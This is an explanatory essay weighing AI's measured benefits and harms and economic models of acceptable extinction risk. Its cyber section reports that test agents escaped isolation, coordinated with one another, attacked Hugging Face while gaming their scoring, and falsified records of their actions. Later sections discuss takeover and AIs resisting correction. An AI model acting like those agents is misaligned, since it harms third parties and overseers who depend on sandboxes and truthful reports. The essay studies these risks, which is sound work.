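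Some of that increase might have happened without AI. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among co-workers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46 per cent by April 2026. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet started, give average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows as people use AI more.

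The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the study did not measure how useful the extra code was. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Developers did not have to undo changes more often, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but this measure could miss problems that take longer to appear.

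*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also finds, across 224 organisations, that human review tends to fall as automation rises. Among the developers it calls "fleet operators", the share of pull requests reviewed by another person fell below 30 per cent. That share was already about 50 per cent in early 2024, before AI tools of this kind were in use, so AI does not fully explain their low rate of review.

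Even good code helps nobody until it becomes part of a working product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched each AI user with a similar developer from a year earlier. AI tools raised the number of saved code changes by 180 per cent, but the number of projects by only 50 per cent and released versions by 30 per cent. Developers also published more new apps across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

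Demirer and colleagues explain this by a "weak link". AI writes code quickly, but people still have to review it and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. In a simplified version with one stage, where code $C$ and human effort $H$ have equal weight, output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

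If both start at 1, tripling the code raises output by about 24 per cent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent. That ceiling would rise if AI could also do the reviewing reliably. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and new apps may need longer to find an audience, so it could miss some of the benefit.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI writes 29 per cent of functions in the Python programming language in the United States, but has raised programmers' quarterly output by only 3.6 per cent.

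In some jobs, the activity that AI speeds up is closer to the final output. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond reported in 2025 that an AI assistant helped about 5,000 customer-service workers resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour, with larger gains for beginners. A resolved problem is what the customer wanted, so the gain is less likely to be lost before it reaches the customer.

### Medicine and science

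The best evidence on AI in medicine comes from randomised trials. One trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. The AI helped radiologists find 29 per cent more cancers while cutting their reading work by 44 per cent. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings. In results published in 2026, there were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result suggests that the lighter workload did not make screening worse.

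AI has helped scientists too. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 the organisers of a competition tested AlphaFold on proteins whose shapes other scientists had measured but not yet published, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as the measurements. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Biologists now use AlphaFold routinely, though nobody has a good estimate of how many patients it has helped.

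New medicines take longer to test. In 2025 researchers published a trial of rentosertib, a drug that the company Insilico Medicine had developed with AI to treat a fatal lung disease. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. Only 71 people took part, so the drug still needs a larger trial.

### Young workers

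Beginners gained most from AI in customer service, but they may also find it harder to get hired. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used American payroll records and found no widespread loss of jobs. However, between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore lower than if it had kept pace by

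$$1-\frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%$$

Firms seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. Employment of young people fell mainly in occupations where AI tends to do people's tasks for them, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Other economists doubt that AI is the main cause. According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), David Deming of Harvard says that hiring of junior workers began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and he suspects remote work. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed higher interest rates. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen among young people both with and without degrees, although graduates are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

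Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains after they account for interest rates and remote work, and kept widening well after rates peaked. But they do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences between occupations began before many people used generative AI.

European evidence is also mixed. Germany's ifo Institute reported in November 2026 that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 14 per cent since the third quarter of 2022, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). The EU agency Eurofound found no disproportionate effect on young people across the bloc. Between 2022 and 2025, the EU's hiring rate fell from 17.9 to 15.9 per cent for people under 30, and from 10.2 to 8.9 per cent for people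 aged 30 to 49, a slightly larger proportional fall. Both findings could be right, since ifo looked at a narrower age group in a single country.

AI may well explain part of the American gap, but nobody knows how much. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the 19 per cent figure would not directly measure the harm, because some of the young people who missed out will have found other work, while others may have lost the early experience that leads to a better job.

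### Fraud, persuasion and mental health

Few crime statistics record whether a fraud used AI, so the evidence is mostly individual cases. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about 25 million dollars after a video call with AI-generated copies of his colleagues. In November 2025 Anthropic said that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude models to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. It estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for them to check.

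AI can also be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. AI persuaded people more reliably than champion debaters and other experts, even when the experts chose the topic, prepared in advance and could win 1,000 pounds. Its main advantage was how quickly it could supply information. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length.

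In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. Fraudsters and propagandists could use the same ability, so it is dual-use in the broad sense. The experiments do not show how often anyone has done so, or how well AI would persuade people who had not agreed to a conversation.

The effects on mental health are harder to measure, because people who are already unhappy may turn to a chatbot for help. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week, but the figure does not show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed them. Several families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to a relative's suicide.

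A carefully designed chatbot can help people with depression or anxiety. In a 2025 trial with 210 adults, Michael Heinz and colleagues found that symptoms fell more among people who used a therapy chatbot for four weeks than among people on a waiting list. Staff supervised the chatbot's messages, which nobody does for ordinary ChatGPT users.

### Electricity and emissions

The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and that generating it released about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Most of this electricity was used for computing other than AI. If AI accounted for 15 per cent, it used about 62 TWh and caused 27 million tonnes of emissions, less than 0.1 per cent of the world's emissions from fossil fuels. If each tonne does 190 dollars of damage to the world through climate change, the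 total was about 5 billion dollars.

Air pollution adds to this. Coal supplied about 30 per cent of data centres' electricity and gas about 26 per cent. At Markandya and Wilkinson's death rates for the two fuels, AI's share of the pollution killed about 500 people in 2024. These harms are small compared with the 97 billion dollars that Americans alone gained, but they fall largely on people who had no say. They have also grown since. In 2025 the agency forecast that data centres would use about 945 TWh in 2030, mainly because of AI.

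### Can AI help a beginner make a virus?

None of these harms comes close to a catastrophe. Clancy's worry that AI could replace the specialists needed to build a biological weapon is more serious. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 that tested part of this worry. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is not known to cause disease. About half the participants had only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

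Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Experts and superforecasters had expected 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without it, so they overestimated both the beginners' ability and how much AI would help them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle cells better than written instructions do.

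The result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with AI. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis planned after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

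Unlike the participants, a real attacker would have to obtain materials and combine the steps. But an attacker might have more skill and time, and could use newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Breaking into computers

AI's ability to attack computers is easier to test, because the whole task is done on a computer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about 50% of the time, up from roughly 10% in early 2024. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. No one defended the simulated network, so a well-protected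 company would be harder to attack.

Three months later, AI systems broke into a real company without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It had reduced their safeguards for the test but tried to keep the AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps) cut off from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

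Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they searched for other ways to get a passing score. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated.

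According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, and most of them already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring system would have accepted. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI, which was often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI could remove confidential details, although METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

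OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on signs that its models were escaping their test environments. One team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. The company's monitoring prompted the investigation that uncovered the attack only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

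The direct damage was modest, and nothing suggests that the agents were trying to hurt people. The incident matters more as evidence about safety arguments. OpenAI had relied on isolating the agents, and the isolation failed in a way its staff did not understand for weeks. Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments applies here, because a low estimate of the risk from an isolated system is of little use if the system can get out.

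### Four years of evidence

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so its record is far shorter than that of nuclear weapons. Even with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe every year, the world would have had about a 66 per cent chance of avoiding one so far. The early years are even less informative than this calculation suggests, because the first ChatGPT could not have carried out anything like the attack on Hugging Face, and its safety record is poor evidence about systems that can.

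Some findings should remain useful for longer than others. Programmers' experience shows that when AI speeds up work, the output can pile up faster than people can check it, and this will probably continue wherever people do the checking. The Hugging Face incident shows that agents can work together to get around controls, and later systems will presumably be better at it unless developers prevent it. By contrast, the biology trial measured how much particular models helped particular beginners, so its result could change with the next model or with better training for users.

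Researchers could follow such changes by repeating a trial with each new generation of AI, but careful trials are slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. By then Anthropic had replaced the models they tested with more capable ones.

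## How much risk of catastrophe would the benefits of advanced AI justify?

Estimates of the extinction risk worth taking for advanced AI range from about 1 in 87,000 to 97 per cent. The range comes mainly from different assumptions about whether AI would let people live much longer, how much extra wealth matters to people who are already rich, and whether future generations count. Most forecasts of the actual risk fall between these extremes, so whether advanced AI is worth the risk depends on ethical and economic assumptions as well as on the forecasts.

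### Growth against a chance of extinction

The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, five times the usual American rate, but might end humanity. In his simplest model, people can use the AI for as long as they like, and each year of use adds a chance $\delta$ of extinction. Let $g$ be the growth rate and $v$ the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of use gains $g$ and costs $\delta v$, so people should stop when

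$$v = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about 250,000 dollars. The average American consumes about 40,000 dollars' worth of goods and services a year, so $v$, the ratio of these two figures, is now about 6. If the AI carries a 1 per cent risk each year, people should use it until $v$ reaches 10. If the risk is 2 per cent, the stopping point is 5, which Americans have already passed, so they should never start. Jones made up both risks to show how sensitive the answer is to them.

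How long $v$ takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 1, each doubling of consumption is equally welcome. People should then use the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a one in three chance of extinction along the way. If $\gamma$ is 2, the welfare from a year with consumption $c$ (where today's level is 1) is

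$$u = 7 - \frac{1}{c}$$

Today's welfare is then 6, doubling consumption raises it to 6.5, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. People should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk of catastrophe.

In Jones's second model, people gamble only once, when they adopt the AI. If success made everyone infinitely rich at once, then with $\gamma$ at 2, welfare would rise from 6 to 7, which would justify a risk of at most one in seven. Jones's cut-off is half that, about 7 per cent, because people would get 2 per cent richer each year even without AI.

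Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because an extra year of life does not lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones supposes that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With his discount rate of 1 per cent, after allowing for births, the present value of a life rises from 50 years to about 67. That alone would justify a 25 per cent risk of extinction. The table gives his cut-offs.

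| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If $\gamma$ is 1 or less, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and economists more often assume a $\gamma$ above 1.

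Giving more weight to the future lowers the cut-off if AI only makes people richer, since extinction would destroy more. But if AI also lengthens lives, the extra weight raises the cut-off above 90 per cent, even when $\gamma$ is 3, because every later generation would live longer too. This result depends on the odd assumption that death rates without AI would stay the same for ever. If ordinary medicine would double life expectancy in 200 years anyway, refusing AI would mean losing two centuries of longer lives, while extinction would also destroy everything after that.

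Jones leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer. He also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and acknowledges that many people would disagree.

### A stricter economic model

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much lower cut-offs. "P(doom)" is a popular name for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. Growiec and Prettner build it from four others. They let $p_1$ be the chance that AI becomes better than people at every economically valuable task, and $p_2$ the chance that it then takes over, so that people can no longer overrule its decisions. The chance that its goals conflict with human well-being (that it is "misaligned") is $p_3$. Even an AI with good goals might refuse to let anyone correct them when circumstances change, and the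 chance of that is $p_4$. Then

$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1p_2p_3 + p_1p_2(1-p_3)\,p_4$$

If all four are one half, the total is about 19 per cent.

In this account, an AI could take over without being hostile. If it maximised too short a list of goods, it could leave out something people need to survive, such as fresh water. Rapid growth could also have side effects that build up for decades, or people could come to depend on an AI that one day stops working. Growiec and Prettner think only a takeover would bring explosive growth, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. On their view, the largest economic gains therefore come with a risk of extinction.

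The next table compares growth of 30 per cent a year after a takeover with 1.75 per cent without one, at a discount rate of 3 per cent. The last column treats extinction as certain and gives the earliest date it could happen for the growth to have been worth it.

| $\gamma$ | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 20 years after the takeover |
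| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 a realistic value of $\gamma$. (One sentence in their paper gives the matching cut-off as 0.0028 per cent, but their table has 0.0028, which is 0.28 per cent.)

Their model leaves out longer lives, but their cut-offs are far below even Jones's figures for wealth alone, mainly because of how they measure welfare today. Their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive. With $\gamma$ at 2, that puts today's welfare within about 0.002 per cent of the highest possible level, so further wealth hardly matters. With $\gamma$ at 1.5, it makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones's figure of 6 is based on how much people value their own safety, and nobody behaves as if the figure were 430. The cut-offs below 1 per cent are therefore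 probably much too strict, even for an AI that brings only wealth.

### Paying for a lower risk

Growiec and Prettner also find that society should pay a great deal to make AI safer, even if it values wealth so highly that it would accept the gamble. Jones (2025) tries to estimate how much in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway, and counts only people alive now.

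He starts with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3 per cent. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output by staying at home and closing businesses. US government agencies value a life at about 10 million dollars, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, which is more than a year's output per head. Spread over 20 years, that sum would justify spending about 5 per cent of output a year if the spending removed the whole risk.

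Jones's full model starts with a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the next ten years. He assumes that safety work could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending an entire year's output would achieve half of that reduction. The best level of spending is then 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years, or 8.3 per cent if the initial risk is 0.5 per cent. When he varies the assumptions at random, the average best level is above 8 per cent. Spending at least 1 per cent is worthwhile in most cases, but not if the risk is low and the spending achieves little.

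The 15.8 per cent figure looks too high on Jones's own assumptions. Halving a 1 per cent risk is worth at most 50,000 dollars per person, but 15.8 per cent of American output for ten years is about 134,000 dollars per person. Jones appears to measure the value of life against one year's income and the spending against ten years' income. If both were measured in the same unit, the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and spending nothing would be best.

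His broader conclusion could still be right, because with a 5 per cent risk the first dollar would buy about two dollars' worth of safety. Early work may also achieve far more per dollar than he assumes, since the world now spends only a tiny fraction of 1 per cent of its output on safety research.

### When the benefit is a much longer life

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that people alive today might reasonably accept a very high risk of catastrophe to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day and superintelligence might cure ageing. He takes a person-affecting view, so his argument does not count future generations.

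The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would let everyone stay as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, with a yearly death rate of about 0.07 per cent. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1{,}400 > 40 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x < 1-\frac{40}{1{,}400} \approx 97\%$$

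More generally, the launch increases expected life, adjusted for quality, when

$$x < 1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}$$

Here $m_0$ is the current yearly death rate and $m_1$ is the rate after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is $q_0$ before the launch and $q_1$ after it. Life expectancy is one divided by the death rate, so $m_0$ is 1/40 and $m_1$ is 1/1,400. If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold would be $1-40/60$, or about 33 per cent. If it also made each year twice as good, the threshold would be 67 per cent.

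This simple formula gives a person's thousandth year of life the same value as their next year. Bostrom doubts that most people value years this way, since few would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once. He uses an estimate from health economics which implies that the value of a life grows with its length to the power of 0.74. He also considers people who care less about the distant future, which can be represented by adding a discount rate of 3 per cent to both death rates in the formula. The table shows how these changes affect the simple threshold.

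| Remaining life expectancy after success | Every year counts equally | Extra years count for less | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 93% | 44% |
| 60 years | 33% | 26% | 15% |

Discounting makes by far the larger difference for very long lives, because at 3 per cent a year the later centuries are worth almost nothing today. It also explains much of the gap between Bostrom's and Jones's results. Putting Jones's death rates and discount rate into the same formula gives his 25 per cent.

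Bostrom then allows for the possibility of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Each year of delay costs the average person a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before the launch. If safety work reduces the risk at a continuous rate $r$, his model implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

$$x^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

This level does not depend on how high the risk was at first, so a more dangerous starting point means only a longer wait.

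| Fall in risk each year | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |

In Bostrom's model, when safety improves slowly, people launch advanced AI at a 32 per cent risk of killing everyone, because many of them would die of old age before the risk fell much further. A 3 per cent discount rate lowers that figure to about 23 per cent.

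Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test that system directly. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point, then pausing for months or a few years before full use. If safety tests are informative, developers would base the decision to launch on the results rather than on a date fixed in advance.

Bostrom warns that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In reply to critics, he has said that the 97 per cent threshold is only the level of risk below which a launch would raise life expectancy. He did not mean that a 97 per cent risk would be acceptable.

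### What the life-expectancy calculation leaves out

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds such warnings inadequate. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving future generations for later work, because policymakers could use it to justify rushing. He also thinks the calculation misrepresents what people want. He expects that most people, if asked what chance of extinction in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95 per cent or even 1 per cent.

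People want things that a sum of healthy years leaves out, such as good lives for their children, a world they understand and the survival of humanity. Bostrom considers that grandparents may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may prefer an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. This argument does not address the wish for humanity to survive, which extinction would frustrate for young and old alike.

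People disagree about how strong that wish is. Sceptics point to falling birth rates and to governments that leave large debts to their successors. Others note that governments plan to keep nuclear waste safe for centuries. Neither is a very good measure of the wish. Someone can choose to have no children, for example, and still be horrified by the thought of human extinction.

One reader of Bostrom's paper compared his gamble with a policy of killing a randomly chosen 97 per cent of people so that the remaining 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be the same, yet almost everyone would consider the policy monstrous. The gamble is arguably worse, because the policy would leave 240 million survivors who could have descendants, while the gamble would probably leave nobody. Bostrom replied that killing people at random may be wrong in a way that allowing a risky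 technology is not, and that the policy would produce far more unequal outcomes. These are reasons to object to the policy, but they don't make the gamble acceptable.

The gains from a successful launch would also be unequal. If it gave everyone 20 more years, the formula's threshold would be about 69 per cent for an 80-year-old with nine years left, but only 25 per cent for a 20-year-old with 60 years left. Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. His argument assumes they would receive the benefits. Some of his critics fear that whoever controlled a superintelligence could dominate everyone else permanently, and that for many people this would be worse than death. The formula cannot represent such an outcome, because it requires the quality of life after a successful launch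 to be positive.

Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

The medical assumptions are speculative too, though the 97 per cent threshold depends on them less than one might expect. If a successful launch had only a one in ten chance of extending life to 1,400 years, and otherwise left it at 40, the threshold would still be 77 per cent. It matters more whether people could get the same medicine safely. Narrower AI or ordinary research might slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that waiting 50 years for safer AI might make sense if people could be confident that the rate of age-related decline would soon fall by 90 per cent, since most of them would still be alive.

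### Counting future generations

An impersonal view brings back the lives that Bostrom's calculation leaves out. Suppose that $N$ people are alive now and that future people would live $F$ years in total if humanity survived. Suppose also that later generations would get the same medicine whether or not people build superintelligence now, since someone would probably discover it eventually. The launch is then worthwhile if

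$$x < \frac{1{,}360\,N}{1{,}400\,N+F}$$

With 8 billion people alive now and a trillion future people who each live 70 years, the threshold falls from 97 to about 13 per cent. With $10^{16}$ future people, it is about 1 in 64,000.

These thresholds assume that humanity would be safe without superintelligence. If a successful launch also protected people from engineered pandemics and other dangers, it could be worth a larger risk. When the future is very valuable, the threshold is roughly the risk that superintelligence would remove. In 2020 Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, with AI accounting for 10 percentage points and everything else for about 7. On his figures, even if a successful launch ended all the other risks, launching would reduce the total risk only if AI's own risk were below about 7 per cent.

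The case for waiting is also much stronger on an impersonal view. If a trillion future lives are at stake, a 50-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, on this view, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made humanity safer.

### How likely do people think catastrophe is?

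Nobody has a reliable way to measure the risk, and people who give estimates are often estimating the probability of different events. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey, which covered 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Metaculus, a forecasting website, collects predictions from its users. Growiec and Prettner list estimates by well-known figures, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have given estimates in public.

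| Source | Date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Listed in 2026 | AI catastrophe | Below 0.01% |
| Superforecasters, median | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament, median | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Metaculus, mean | March 2026 | AI causes extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | About 3% |
| AI researchers, median | Late 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
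| Ord | 2020 | Unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century | 10% |
| Hinton | December 2024 | AI causes extinction within 30 years | 10–20% |
| Amodei | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Yudkowsky | Listed in 2026 | AI catastrophe | Above 95% |

Small changes in wording can greatly change the answers. Grace and her colleagues asked another group of researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by a human inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10 per cent, twice the median for the broader question, even though the narrower event is part of the broader one and cannot be more likely. A minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean answers to both questions to between 16 and 20 per cent. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part, and those most interested in the subject may have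 been more likely to reply.

The superforecasters' figure has a different weakness, which is that they seem to have underestimated how fast AI would progress. In the 2022 tournament, they gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. This doesn't show that they were wrong about extinction, but expecting such slow progress gave them less reason to worry about it.

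These forecasts also differ from the $x$ in Bostrom's formula, which is the chance of catastrophe if people launch superintelligence. A forecast for 2100 includes the possibility that nobody launches it by then. If the superforecasters thought there was a 50 per cent chance of a launch by 2100, their figure of 0.38 per cent would imply a risk of 0.76 per cent from launching. Disempowerment complicates the comparison further, because people might survive it and some might even live well. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence would not necessarily kill everyone.

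The next table compares some of these probabilities with the thresholds. "Negative" means that building advanced AI would be worse in expectation than never building it, if the chance of extinction were the probability at the top of the column.

| What counts, and what success brings | Threshold | 0.38% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now; 1,400 years of life | 97% | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive | Negative |
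| People alive now; 60 years of life | 33% | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| Jones, $\gamma = 2$; infinite consumption and doubled life expectancy | 30% | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| People alive now; 60 years of life, discounted at 3% | 15% | Positive | Positive | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| A trillion future lives as well; 1,400 years of life for people alive now | 13% | Positive | Positive | Positive | Negative | Negative |
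| Jones, $\gamma = 2$; infinite consumption only | 7% | Positive | Positive | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| Growiec and Prettner, $\gamma = 1.5$; 30% growth only | 0.28% | Negative | Negative | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| $10^{16}$ future lives as well; 1,400 years of life for people alive now | 0.0016% | Negative | Negative | Negative | Negative | Negative |

At the researchers' median of 5 per cent, advanced AI is net-negative only in the last two rows. One relies on Growiec and Prettner's doubtful measure of welfare, and the other on the assumption that the future will be enormous. Even if advanced AI is net-positive, delaying its launch may be better than launching immediately. In Bostrom's model, someone facing a 20 per cent risk that falls by a fifth each year should wait about three years, although 20 per cent is far below his 97 per cent threshold.

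### The case for near-certain catastrophe

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares would forbid superintelligence for the foreseeable future. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* starts from how developers make AI. They adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves as they want in training, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and they understand little about why the result works. A system that behaves well in training could therefore be pursuing a different goal that only happened to produce good behaviour there.

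Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to depart from its developers' intentions, with results that nobody can predict, and they compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who ate energy-rich food and had many children, which left humans with a taste for sweetness and a liking for sex rather than a desire to spread their genes. Once people had the technology, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence could harm people without hating them, because most goals are easier to achieve with more energy and raw materials, and with nobody able to switch the system off.

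The most important step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is that developers would get only one chance. Engineers normally learn from failures, but a superintelligence that escaped control would not let anyone correct the mistake. Methods that work on weaker systems might fail on the first one powerful enough to defeat humanity. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that catastrophe is almost certain, the dispute about future generations hardly matters, because advanced AI is net-negative in every row of the table. They would still like humanity to build superintelligence after a long delay.

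Evolution may not be a good guide to AI development. Developers can, to some extent, inspect AI systems' internals, test the systems in artificial situations and change their methods in response to the results, and evolution had no equivalent. The argument gives more reason to distrust claims that AI is safe than to put the chance of disaster above 95 per cent. Unpredictable goals could be dangerous, but it takes further assumptions to conclude that nearly all of them would lead to extinction and that nobody would notice in time.

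### The case for ordinary risk

Narayanan and Kapoor think this whole picture is mistaken. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. A system gains power mostly when people connect it to factories, bank accounts or weapons. Companies usually do this gradually, after testing, especially where mistakes would have serious consequences. An AI that took instructions far too literally, or ignored obvious human wishes, would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones.

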